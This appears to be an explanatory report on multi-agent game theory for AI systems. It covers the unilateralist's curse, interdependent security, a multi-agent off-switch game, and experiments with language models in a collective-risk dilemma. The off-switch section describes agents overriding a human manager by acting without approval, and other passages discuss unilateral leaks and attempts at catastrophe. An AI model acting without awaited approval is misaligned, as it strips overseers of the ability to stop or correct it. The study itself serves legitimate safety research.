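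If each of 50 agents correctly rejects a harmful action 98% of the time (q = 0.02, n = 50), the chance that at least one agent takes it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the agents' errors are normally distributed, q is 0.02 when the harm is about twice the standard deviation of an agent's error. For an action about half as harmful, q rises to 0.16, and the chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

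This harm can occur even when no agent is selfish or biased in its judgement. As a group grows, the average of many independent estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate moves further above it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same effect works in reverse when everyone must take part and any member can refuse, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The most pessimistic member then decides the outcome, so a stag hunt can fail because of an honest misjudgement as well as fear.

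The figure of 0.64 assumes that errors are independent. If fifty copies of a model always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 0.02. Real systems seem to fall in between. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examines 53,382 cases in which one of 14 fast AI systems had all the facts right and still chose the wrong action. In 56% of them, at least seven of the 14 systems made this kind of mistake in the same situation, compared with 16% when the researchers shuffled the errors at random. Shared errors make it less likely that one agent will act alone, but also less likely that another agent will notice the problem.

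The formula also leaves out how people react to failed attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, calls the formula naive for this reason and considers a policy of withdrawing all AI systems after the first clear attempt at a catastrophe. Suppose each system makes such an attempt with probability 0.02, and one attempt in ten succeeds. With 50 systems and no reaction, the chance of a catastrophe is 9.5%. Withdrawing every system after the first failure lowers it to 6.4%. With 500 systems, the chance is 63% without the policy and 10% with it. But the policy works only if attempts come one at a time and people notice the failures. It doesn't help when the first attempt succeeds, as usually happens when an agent tries to publish a secret.

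### Correcting for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. An agent that could act alone for the common good should become less ready to do so, until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting. One way to do this is to share evidence and arguments before anyone decides. This takes time, and the agents may not know who else could act. If they are deciding whether to release dangerous information, sharing it may itself do the damage. Agents can also still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

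Agents that cannot communicate can still correct for the curse. The winner of an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so a careful bidder offers less than their estimate. Similarly, an agent can estimate what the action is worth assuming all the others have decided against it, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues work out the best cut-off when true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should require at least 0.54, and each of four should require at least 1. With four agents, the higher cut-off reduces the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. It also reduces the chance that someone takes an action worth +1, from almost 100% to 94%.

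People often fail to make this kind of correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman in which buyers bid for a company whose value only the seller knew. The seller accepts only if the bid is at least as high as that value, so an acceptance is a sign that the company is worth less than the buyer might have hoped. In one version the best bid was 3.00, a buyer who ignored this would bid 3.56, and the actual bids were even higher. In another version, ignoring it would lead a buyer to bid too little, and people bid even less. These buyers faced a single seller instead of rival bidders, but the mistake is closely related.

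Another remedy is for agents to keep their own opinions and leave the decision to someone else. Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting the tallest person decide, because one estimate has no tendency to be the highest. A majority vote does better. For five agents with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the model gives:

| Who decides | Action worth −1 goes ahead | Action worth +1 goes ahead |
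|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 58% | 99.99% |
| One chosen agent | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

The vote works so well because it fails only if three of the five agents make the same mistake. If all five are copies that share their mistakes, a vote is no better than asking one of them. The agents must also respect the result. American microbiologists managed this in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar the next year could agree on guidelines.

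Deference can also block good actions. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the war in Vietnam. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that the principle would have done more good than harm over the course of history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, overstates this concession by treating it as an admission that the historical record is against them.

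Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that a vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. They also suggest that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. The disagreement depends largely on whether group members would otherwise act too readily or too rarely. On the cloud platform, requiring a majority before any agent acts would stop an agent from installing a bad update, but it could also stop the only agent that had noticed an intruder from shutting the platform down.

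### When others' neglect makes protection less useful

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. The bag containing the bomb entered the airline system in Malta and travelled through Frankfurt to London, where it was loaded onto the flight. Nobody inspected it in Frankfurt or London. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) examines whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves when their risk also depends on what others do.

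Their basic model has two airlines. An airline that does not screen has a probability p = 0.2 of losing L = 1,000 to a bomb in its own bags. It also passes a bomb to the other airline with probability q = 0.1. Screening removes an airline's own risk but not the risk from transferred bags. The probabilities are far higher than in real aviation and serve only to make the arithmetic easy. If screening costs 185, one airline's expected costs are:

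| One airline's expected cost | Other screens | Other does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 185 | 285 |
| Does not screen | 200 | 280 |

When neither airline screens, the expected cost is 280 rather than 300, because two bombs do no more damage than one. A transferred bomb adds to the loss only in the 80% of cases without a bomb in the airline's own bags, so the total is 200 + 0.8 × 100. Screening therefore saves pL = 200 if the other airline screens, but only pL(1 − q) = 180 if it does not, because a transferred bag would sometimes have destroyed the plane anyway. If losses simply added up, screening would save 200 in both cases, and the other airline's choice would not affect the incentive to screen.

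If screening costs less than 180, each airline screens whatever the other does. If it costs between 180 and 200, there are two Nash equilibria, one where both airlines screen and one where neither does, so they are in a stag hunt. If it costs between 200 and 280, they face a prisoner's dilemma.

Within the stag-hunt range, it does not take much to get both airlines to screen. When screening costs 185, an airline should screen if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to do so. A fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening would make screening the better choice whatever the other airline does, so neither would pay it. A subsidy of the same size would also work, but the government would have to pay it.

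The effect of group size depends on how the harm spreads. A bag can explode on only one plane, so adding airlines spreads the same danger over more of them. With ten airlines, the lower end of the stag-hunt range is still about 181. A computer virus, by contrast, can reach every machine on a network. If each unprotected machine infects any given other machine with probability 0.1, protecting one's own machine is worth 200 × 0.9ᵏ when k others are unprotected. This value falls from 180 with one other unprotected machine to 77 with nine and about 1 with 49, so buying protection is close to pointless in a large network where nobody else has it.

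AI agents that pass work to one another are probably more like the computers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that errors can spread between agents, but notes that evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems is still limited.

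### Tipping a group into protection

Protection is worth more when others have it, so a few agents that adopt it first can make it worthwhile for the rest to follow. Kunreuther and Heal call this *tipping*, after work by the economist Thomas Schelling. In a network of ten machines with the figures above, protection is worth 162 to an owner when two other machines are unprotected, but only 146 when three are. If protection costs 150, seven owners must commit to it before each of the others gains by joining them. If it costs 100, three committed owners are enough.

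The seven may need support at first, since none of them would go first alone. They do not need it permanently, because once all ten machines have protection, it is worth 200 to each owner and costs 150. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest to persuade.

Participants can also try to change how harm spreads. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require screening and that its members could refuse bags from airlines that do not comply. The operator of an AI platform could have its agents reject work from any agent that skips its checks. Rejecting that work protects the careful agents directly and gives the careless ones a reason to change.

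### Agents that wait alone but not together

The airlines' incentives depend on each other because their losses are not additive. An agent's willingness to let people stop it can similarly depend on other agents. AI researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it allows humans to oversee it, modify it and shut it down. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, models one agent deciding whether to wait for approval. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends it to several agents.

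In the single-agent game, the agent is considering an action worth u to both itself and a human overseer, but it does not know u. It can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. Its belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human knows u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1). When β is close to zero the human almost always decides correctly, and when β is very large the decision is close to a coin toss. Waiting is at least as good for the agent as either alternative exactly when

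|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

Waiting helps when the human stops a harmful action and hurts when the human stops a good one. An agent therefore has less reason to wait if it is more certain of its estimate or its overseer is less reliable. The exact limit follows from the human refusing bad actions more often than good ones. Weighting the possible values of u to reflect this moves the centre of the agent's bell curve from μ down to μ − σ²/(2β). Waiting is better than acting if the new centre is below zero. By symmetry, an agent with a very negative μ prefers to switch itself off. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

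With two agents, the result is worth u₁ if only the first acts, u₂ if only the second acts, and f(u₁, u₂) if both do. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is switched off. They call the group corrigible if both agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no agent strictly prefers acting or switching off to waiting in any equilibrium.

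If the joint utility is the sum of the agents' utilities, f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂, then a group of individually corrigible agents is also corrigible. Any given action by the second agent adds the same amount to the value of each of the first agent's options, so it doesn't change how those options rank. Agrawal and colleagues prove this result for any number of agents. It can fail when the utilities are combined in a way other than addition.

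In their main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign and share a human manager. If both campaigns run, they split a budget, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = β = 1. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each would wait if it were alone. Together they face these expected payoffs, with agent 1's estimate first:

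| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents plan to wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign without approval. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. Both acting is the only pure equilibrium (one in which neither agent randomises), and each agent expects it to be worse than if both had waited. If an agent waits, the manager could choose to run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. The agent can prevent this by launching its own campaign.

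A promise from agent 2 to wait would not solve this, because agent 1 prefers to act even when sure that agent 2 will wait. A rule forcing only agent 1 to wait would be enough, since agent 2 would then wait voluntarily. The example also works with values further below the limit. With the same budget split, both agents acting is an equilibrium whenever each values its own campaign at more than 0.3 and the other's equally far below zero.

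It depends on both agents knowing that they disagree and continuing to disagree. Bostrom and colleagues note, in discussing their remedies, that Robert Aumann proved that fully rational agents with the same prior beliefs could not disagree in this way. If both held agent 1's beliefs, agent 2 would scrap its campaign and agent 1 would wait. The group would still count as incorrigible, because agent 2 prefers switching off to waiting, but neither agent would override the manager.

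Agents can also override the human without any disagreement. If running both campaigns added a bonus of 0.15 to the sum of their values, an agent with a μ of 0.4 would wait on its own but act when the other agent acts, because 0.4 plus the bonus is 0.55, which is above the limit.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used a cyber crisis between two nations as an illustration, with payoffs they chose by hand. If both nations' AI systems wait for their governments, each side receives 6, and if both act, each receives 3. If only one acts, its side receives 4 and the other receives 2. This is another stag hunt, in which each system should wait if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait. Unlike in the advertising case, a credible promise to wait could be enough to get both systems to do so.

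These results come from a simple model, not from observations of real agents. The analysis of non-additive utilities covers only two agents, which move simultaneously, cannot communicate and do not learn. It considers only pure equilibria. For some beliefs none exist, and the group is then neither corrigible nor incorrigible under the paper's definitions. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with many other ways of combining utilities, but leave the details to a longer version. Their agents have no hostile aims. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had earlier analysed a two-player game in which one agent defends against an adversary.

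### What a test of one agent can miss

Suppose an operator wants to know whether ten agents are safe to run together and tests each one alone. If the only danger is misjudgement, the tests are useful because they measure how often each agent makes a mistake. The operator can then estimate the group's risk after finding out how much the agents' mistakes overlap. With interdependent security, the same tests are misleading, because an agent that protects itself at a cost of 185 when tested alone may stop doing so among unprotected agents. The advertising agents would also pass, since each waits when the other is off.

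Adding agents directly raises the chance that one of them makes an independent mistake. It also weakens the incentive to take precautions if harm can spread from any agent to all the others, but has little effect on that incentive if each failure reaches only one other agent. The off-switch failure can occur with only two agents.

More information is a good remedy for misjudgement, while an agent whose precautions have lost their value needs an assurance about the others or a penalty. For agents whose effects interact, Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing the system so that utilities are closer to additive, for instance by giving each campaign its own budget in the advertising case. Requiring approval from one human can avoid the need to distinguish these cases, but only if the agents actually wait for it. If fifty agents all wait for the same person, one judgement replaces fifty, and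 the unilateralist's curse disappears. However, an agent that waits reliably on its own may not do so when others can act.

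## When a minimum number of systems must contribute

Many groups need contributions from more than one member but not from all. The ten-agent platform might stay safe as long as eight agents check their updates. Its safety would then be a *threshold public good*, a benefit that everyone receives once contributions reach a set level and nobody receives below it. An agent might skip its check because it doubts that seven others will do theirs, so its effort may be wasted, or because it is sure that eight others will, so its effort is unnecessary.

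### Exactly enough contributors

*Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses a game in which each of n players contributes either a fixed amount or nothing, and the group gets a public good if at least k contribute. Suppose the good is worth v to each player and a contribution costs c, which is less than v.

If exactly k players contribute, each of them is pivotal and would save c but lose v by stopping. The other players would lose c and gain nothing by joining in. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, whichever k players contribute. If more than k contribute, any one of them can save c by stopping without losing the good. If some players contribute but fewer than k, the good isn't provided, so each contributor can save c by stopping. When k is at least two, the only other equilibrium without randomising is the one in which nobody contributes.

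If a platform needs eight of its ten agents to contribute, 45 different sets of eight could do the work. Each set gives a good equilibrium, but each agent prefers the nine in which it is one of the two that skip. In the weakest-link game, by contrast, all the players agree on which equilibrium is best.

Refunding contributions when an effort fails removes the risk of contributing in vain, but not the incentive to leave the work to others. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that every equilibrium in which players don't randomise remains one when a refund is added, and that new ones can appear. For example, if three players contribute where eight are needed, none of the three gains by stopping, because the refund returns their contributions anyway.

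Agents can also randomise. If each agent checks with probability q, a given agent is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the others check, and it is willing to randomise only if c equals v times the probability that it is pivotal. With ten agents and eight needed, that probability is 36q⁷(1 − q)², which never exceeds 0.31. With a hundred agents and eighty needed, it never exceeds about 0.10. This fits Palfrey and Rosenthal's finding that randomised equilibria disappear as the number of agents grows large.

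The same formula shows that the two spare agents that make the platform much more reliable on paper also remove almost all of each agent's incentive to check. Suppose an agent expects each of the other nine to check with probability 0.99. If the platform needs all ten to check, the agent is pivotal with probability 0.91. If it needs only eight, that probability falls to 0.0034, so the agent gains from checking only if it gives up less than about a third of one percent of what a working platform is worth to it.

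### The collective-risk dilemma

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a threshold game in which a group tries to avoid a loss. Six people each received €40. In each of ten rounds, they privately put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then saw what everyone had given. If the account held at least €120 at the end, all six kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they all lost it with a probability p, known in advance. Nobody got their contributions back in either case. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a paper on a later experiment with the same game, the €120 went towards a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

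When p was 0.9, half of the groups reached the target and the rest only just missed it. When p was 0.5, groups generally failed, and when it was 0.1, none succeeded.

Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, call a narrow miss the worst possible result. If a group facing p = 0.9 ends on €118, its members have about €20 each and a one-in-ten chance of keeping it, so each can expect about €2. Each could have expected €4 if nobody had contributed, and would have kept €20 on average if the group had reached exactly €120.

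### The equilibria of the six-player game

Let x be one player's total contribution and X the total from all six. The player's expected payoff is

40 − x if X is at least 120, and (1 − p)(40 − x) if X is less than 120.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, work out the Nash equilibria for any p below 1.

If the group misses the target, any player who contributed would have done better to contribute nothing, because the group would still have missed and the player would have had more to keep. So the only equilibrium that misses the target is the one in which nobody contributes. That outcome is always an equilibrium, even at p = 0.99, because one player can give at most 40 and cannot reach 120 alone.

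No total above 120 is an equilibrium. All contributions are even numbers, so such a total is at least 122, and any contributor can take back 2 and the total will still reach the target.

That leaves a total of exactly 120, so contributing more would be a waste and contributing less would miss the target. A player who is going to miss the target does best to contribute nothing, which yields 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing x yields 40 − x, so the player does so only if x is at most 40p.

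The six limits add up to 240p, so contributions can reach 120 only if p is at least one half. One half is also the *pivot*, the risk above which the group does better on average by reaching the target. Splitting the target equally leaves each player with 20 for certain, while if nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is less than 20 when p is above one half.

At p = 0.5, the only equilibrium that reaches the target is an equal split. At p = 0.9, a player will contribute up to 36 if the target depends on it, so contributions of 36, 36, 36, 12, 0 and 0 are also an equilibrium. Playing over ten rounds doesn't change which totals are possible in equilibrium if the players don't randomise. Huynh and colleagues don't claim that the players' plans would still make sense after an unexpected move.

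### Why slack does not last

When contributions total exactly 120, the group misses the target if any contributor gives less. At p = 0.9 with an equal split, a player who holds back the last 2 units lowers their own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2 and everyone else's from 20 to 2. No player who understands this would do it on purpose. But if one player does it by mistake, the group loses about 90% of its expected payoff because it fell short by a sixtieth of the target.

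Planning to give more than the target requires would protect the group, but a player who expects a surplus has a reason to give less. If all six plan to give 22, the total is 132, and any one of them can cut back to 10 without causing the group to miss the target. If two do so, the total drops to 108 and the group falls short. Whether or not the group reaches the target, a player who gives less than another has a higher expected payoff, because both face the same total and the same lottery.

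This argument assumes that each player knows what the others will do. A player who doesn't may want to give extra as insurance. Suppose that at p = 0.9 everyone is on course to give 20, but there is a chance r that someone will skip the last 2. Giving 2 extra leaves a player with a certain 18, while giving the usual amount leaves 20 − 18r on average. Giving extra is therefore better if r is above 1/9. But only one player needs to give the extra 2, so each would rather someone else did.

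### Five language models in the same game

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, each from a different provider. They chose the kind of models a company might run in large numbers. In every round, each player received a fresh prompt with the rules and the full list of past contributions, and replied with 0, 2 or 4. The prompt did not include the running total, so a model had to add up the contributions to find it.

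In self-play, six copies of one model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from p = 0 to p = 1:

| Model | Average contribution at p = 0 | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.9 | Games reaching the target | Share of best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
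| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | | |

People did much better when the risk was high, whereas four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at every risk level above zero. Grok's contributions varied more and seemed to rise with risk, but most of that rise disappeared when Huynh and colleagues repeated the games.

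A model with a flat line above zero may still be taking the risk into account, because a cautious player might prefer a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40. Economists measure this caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who cares only about the average payoff. At p = 0.1, a coefficient of 0.85 is enough to make contributing the better choice, and a player with a coefficient of 1 or more would contribute at any positive risk.

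Contributions at zero risk are harder to explain. Every system except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed something, even though nobody can lose their savings in this case. Contributing makes the contributor poorer and helps no one else, so neither caution nor generosity explains it.

The success rates also don't show how much each system gave up to reach the target. Gemini and Grok both reached it in every game, but on average a Gemini copy kept 20 units and a Grok copy only 5. Grok's groups usually reached the target of 120 around the seventh round, and each copy then gave another 13 units that the group did not need.

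### Two kinds of last-round failure

Qwen's groups almost always failed in the last round. Its copies gave 2 in 99% of their decisions in the first nine rounds, but 95% of them gave nothing in the tenth. Every group would have reached the target if each copy had repeated its ninth-round contribution.

Across all games with the standard prompt, Qwen skipped the last contribution 93% of the time when the group needed it, and equally often when the others' usual contributions would have been enough. The skipping seems to depend only on the round number. It looks more like an error than a response to fear or temptation, but nearly every copy of Qwen makes it in the same round.

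GPT-5.6 Luna's failures look much more like free riding. In the last round, it skipped in only 2% of cases when its contribution was pivotal, but in 53% of cases when the others could reach the target by giving 2 each. Skipping then is sensible for one player, but when six copies all follow the same reasoning, they risk missing the target. Luna's groups reached the target in 92% of the 99 games where they entered the last round with exactly 108 units and so needed 2 from every copy, but in only 27% of the 26 games where they entered it with 110 to 118 units.

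A rough calculation shows how being ahead can hurt. A group with 110 units needs at least five of its six members to give 2 units. If each member skips independently with probability 0.53, the group gets enough contributions only about 8% of the time. Luna's groups were ahead, which made each copy's contribution seem unnecessary, and too many copies skipped at once.

### Changing the prompt

The standard prompt may have encouraged contributions. It stated that the group "must" reach the target, called the pool a climate account and twice implied an equal split, but it never gave the player a goal. A model that contributes when the risk is zero might be doing what the prompt seems to call for.

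Huynh and colleagues tested this by changing parts of the prompt. Removing the hints at an equal split did not clearly lower any model's contributions. Qwen's average contribution rose from about 18 to 35, and its groups went from never reaching the target to always reaching it. But each copy ended up with 5.2 units instead of 10.8, because the groups now gave far too much. When neutral wording replaced the moral language, four of the five models also still contributed at zero risk.

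Telling the players that only their own final payoff mattered made a bigger difference. At zero risk, average contributions fell from 18.0 under the neutral wording to 0.3 for Claude, from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini and from 18.1 to 4.8 for Qwen, while Grok still gave 36.7. Much of the giving at zero risk therefore seems to come from an unstated goal. But at p = 0.1, Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 each. Only Luna clearly moved towards the best choice for the group at both p = 0.1, where it gave 7.7, and p = 0.9, where it gave 20.1.

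Wording also affected the more specific habits. In one rephrased version with the same rules, Grok's average contribution fell from 35.1 to 20.6. The share of Qwen copies that skipped the last round ranged from 41% to 100% across prompts. A group could therefore succeed or fail because of prompt details that don't change the incentives.

The models' contributions also did not match their own answers about the game. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked which plan had the higher average payoff: giving 2 every round and reaching the target, or giving nothing and missing it. Claude was right every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. At p = 0.1, these three nearly always said that giving nothing had the higher average payoff, yet the copies that answered gave 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 at p = 0.9. A very cautious player could give that answer and still contribute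 without contradiction. The question also stated whether the group would reach the target, which a player does not know when choosing a contribution.

### Playing beside fixed partners

Copies of one model adapt to each other, which makes it hard to determine what any one of them should have done. Huynh and colleagues therefore grouped single copies with five simple programs. The programs always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The researchers did not tell the models that their partners were programs.

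When a model's partners always give 0, the group cannot reach the target, and when they always give 4, the group reaches it without the model's help. In both cases the model does best by giving nothing throughout the game, but no model did so in any of these 500 games. Models played exactly optimally in only 186 of all 1,000 games with programmed partners, and in each of those 186 the model gave a total of 20.

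Giving early can be reasonable for a player that is still learning what its partners do. But after the sixth or seventh round, nothing the model did could change the result. Claude, Gemini and Luna gave almost nothing from then on. Qwen gave about 12 more units when its partners gave nothing and 8 when they gave 4, while Grok gave 11 and 16 in the same two cases. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this giving, since the prompt did not include the running total, though the other three models seem to have worked it out.

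The models responded to their partners, but not in the way that would have maximized their payoffs. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. For a player that always chose the best response, risk would have explained half of the variation.

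When playing with five partners that always gave 2, Qwen missed the target in 47 of 50 games, each time by a single contribution of 2. Gemini, playing with the same kind of partners, reached the target in all 50 games.

### One different member

Huynh and colleagues then put two models in the same group, in every pairing and every split of the six places, at risk levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The clearest results come from groups in which one Qwen copy took the place of a sixth copy of another model. The payoffs below are for each copy of the main model at p = 0.9:

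| Main model | Six copies reach the target | Five copies and one Qwen reach it | Payoff with six copies | Payoff with one Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 | 20.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 | 16.4 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Groups made up only of Gemini copies always reached the required total and earned the best payoff of the four systems, but they contributed no more than that total required. If five Gemini copies give 20 each and a Qwen copy gives 18, the group falls short at 118. Claude's copies give about 21 each, so five of them with the same partner reach roughly 124. Across all the mixed groups, when the total was exactly 108 before the last round, Qwen gave nothing in that round in 92% of cases and Gemini in 0.1%.

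Claude's small excess acts as insurance against missing the target. At p = 0.9, a Claude copy earns about 1.2 units less than a Gemini copy if the sixth player is another copy of the same model, but about 9.5 units more if the sixth player is Qwen. The excess therefore raises the expected payoff if the chance of meeting a partner like Qwen is above about 11%. This break-even point is approximate because the payoffs with Qwen come from only ten games each. At p = 0.1 the excess has no such benefit, because missing the target reduces the expected payoff so little. The results don't show that Claude gives extra as a precaution.

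Grok's groups are just as robust, but its copies contribute more than is worthwhile. If nobody had contributed, each copy would have expected 4 units at p = 0.9, more than it received with or without Qwen.

Slack also has limits. Claude's groups succeeded in 93% of games with two Qwen copies, 77% with three and 23% with five. But a single Grok copy contributed enough for five Qwen copies to reach the target in 25 of 30 games.

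A generous member does not always help, because others may give less in response. Luna gave 10.5 units on average when grouped with five Grok copies, compared with about 19 when grouped with five copies of another model. Claude and Gemini also gave less alongside Grok, but mostly because they stopped when the total reached 120, whereas Luna held back from the start. Five Luna copies and one Grok copy reached the target in 77% of games, about the same as six Luna copies. Five Luna copies and one Claude copy reached it in only 53%, probably because Claude's extra contributions put the group slightly ahead, which is when Luna tends to skip contributing.

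These comparisons cover one game, one model per provider, and ten games for each combination of models, places and risk. The mixed groups all used the standard prompt, which matters because Qwen's last-round skipping depends so much on wording. Within a condition, each model always held the same places in the group, so position may have affected the results. Kumar and colleagues also ran a collective-risk game, but only at p = 0.5 and with a target equal to a tenth of the maximum the players could give. Their results therefore cannot show whether the lack of response to risk is common.

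### Building in a margin

The equilibrium analysis and the results from the mixed groups both suggest that operators should not rely on agents to provide a safety margin voluntarily. An agent that reasons well about its own payoff has an incentive to remove the margin, as Luna partly did, and an agent that gives only its fair share never creates one.

An operator can instead include the margin in the requirement. If a group really needs 120 units but its members lose their savings whenever they fall short of 132, an equal split is 22 each, and one member can hold back as much as 12 without causing the underlying harm. Under the higher target, each member contributes 2 more units and the pivot rises from 0.5 to 0.55. This works only if members are penalised for missing 132. If they know that nothing happens until the total falls below 120, the extra 12 units are ordinary slack, and each member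 can again gain by cutting back. On the ten-agent platform, the operator could require all ten checks when eight are enough, and penalise each agent that skips its check instead of waiting for the platform to fail.

The size of the margin should depend on the kind of deviation the operator expects. One Qwen copy that skips its last turn leaves a group of fair-sharers 2 units short, but a group of six copies falls 12 short because they all skip that turn. A member that never gave anything would leave five fair-sharers 20 short, and even Claude's groups, whose members usually give about 21 each, would miss the target. A hostile member could also stop contributing only when it was too late for the group to make up the difference. The 30 successes in 30 games therefore show only that Claude's groups can absorb one small, predictable shortfall. Screening each model with its own copies would not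 have revealed the difference between Claude and Gemini, since both reached the target in all 60 of those games.

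## When one well-behaved system is enough

If an intruder gets into the ten-agent platform, any agent that notices can shut down the affected part, and a second shutdown adds nothing. This is a *best-shot game*, in which the highest contribution determines the shared result. Suppose each agent chooses how hard to look for intruders, on a scale from 0 to 10, and gains more from a one-unit rise in the highest effort than it loses by making one more unit of effort itself. An agent making less effort than another does better to stop, because its effort doesn't change the result, while the agent making the highest effort does better to raise it to 10. If the agents don't randomise, in equilibrium one of them makes an effort of 10 and the other nine make none. There are ten such equilibria, and each agent prefers the nine in which another agent does the work.

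### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a version with two effort levels. Each of n players either volunteers or does not. If at least one volunteers, every player receives a benefit b, and each volunteer gives up a smaller amount c. If nobody volunteers, everyone receives nothing.

A player who expects nobody else to volunteer gains b − c by volunteering, and a player who expects someone else to volunteer avoids c by holding back. Universal inaction is therefore not an equilibrium, although it is one when a group needs two or more contributors. Doubt about the others is a reason to volunteer here, whereas it makes a hunter leave the stag hunt. The danger is that everyone holds back because each player is confident that someone else will volunteer.

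The outcome with exactly one volunteer is an equilibrium, but Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually can't reach it without coordination. Identical agents that cannot communicate have no way of settling which of them it should be. They can, however, all volunteer with the same probability p. An agent is willing to randomise only if both actions have the same expected payoff. Volunteering yields b − c for certain, and holding back yields b if at least one of the n − 1 others volunteers, so

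b − c = b · [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹], which simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

Each agent therefore volunteers with probability p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

| Players | Each one volunteers, c/b = 0.1 | Nobody volunteers, c/b = 0.1 | Nobody volunteers, c/b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.032 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.077 | 0.46 |
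| 100 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.50 |

A group of ten is nearly eight times as likely as a pair to go without help when the cost of helping, c, is a tenth of its benefit, b. An agent randomises only if it is indifferent between acting and waiting, so it must think the chance that all the others will wait is exactly c/b, however many others there are. The group fails if this agent waits too, so the chance of failure is c/b times the chance that this agent waits. In a pair, the agent waits 10% of the time, so the chance of failure is a tenth of c/b. In a large group it almost always waits, so the chance of failure approaches c/b.

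When each of ten agents had a fixed reliability of 0.99, the chance of failure was 10⁻²⁰. In this equilibrium it is 0.077, entirely because each agent has a reason to leave the work to the others. *Let George Do It* presents Diekmann's game as a simple model of this tension and quotes the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good.

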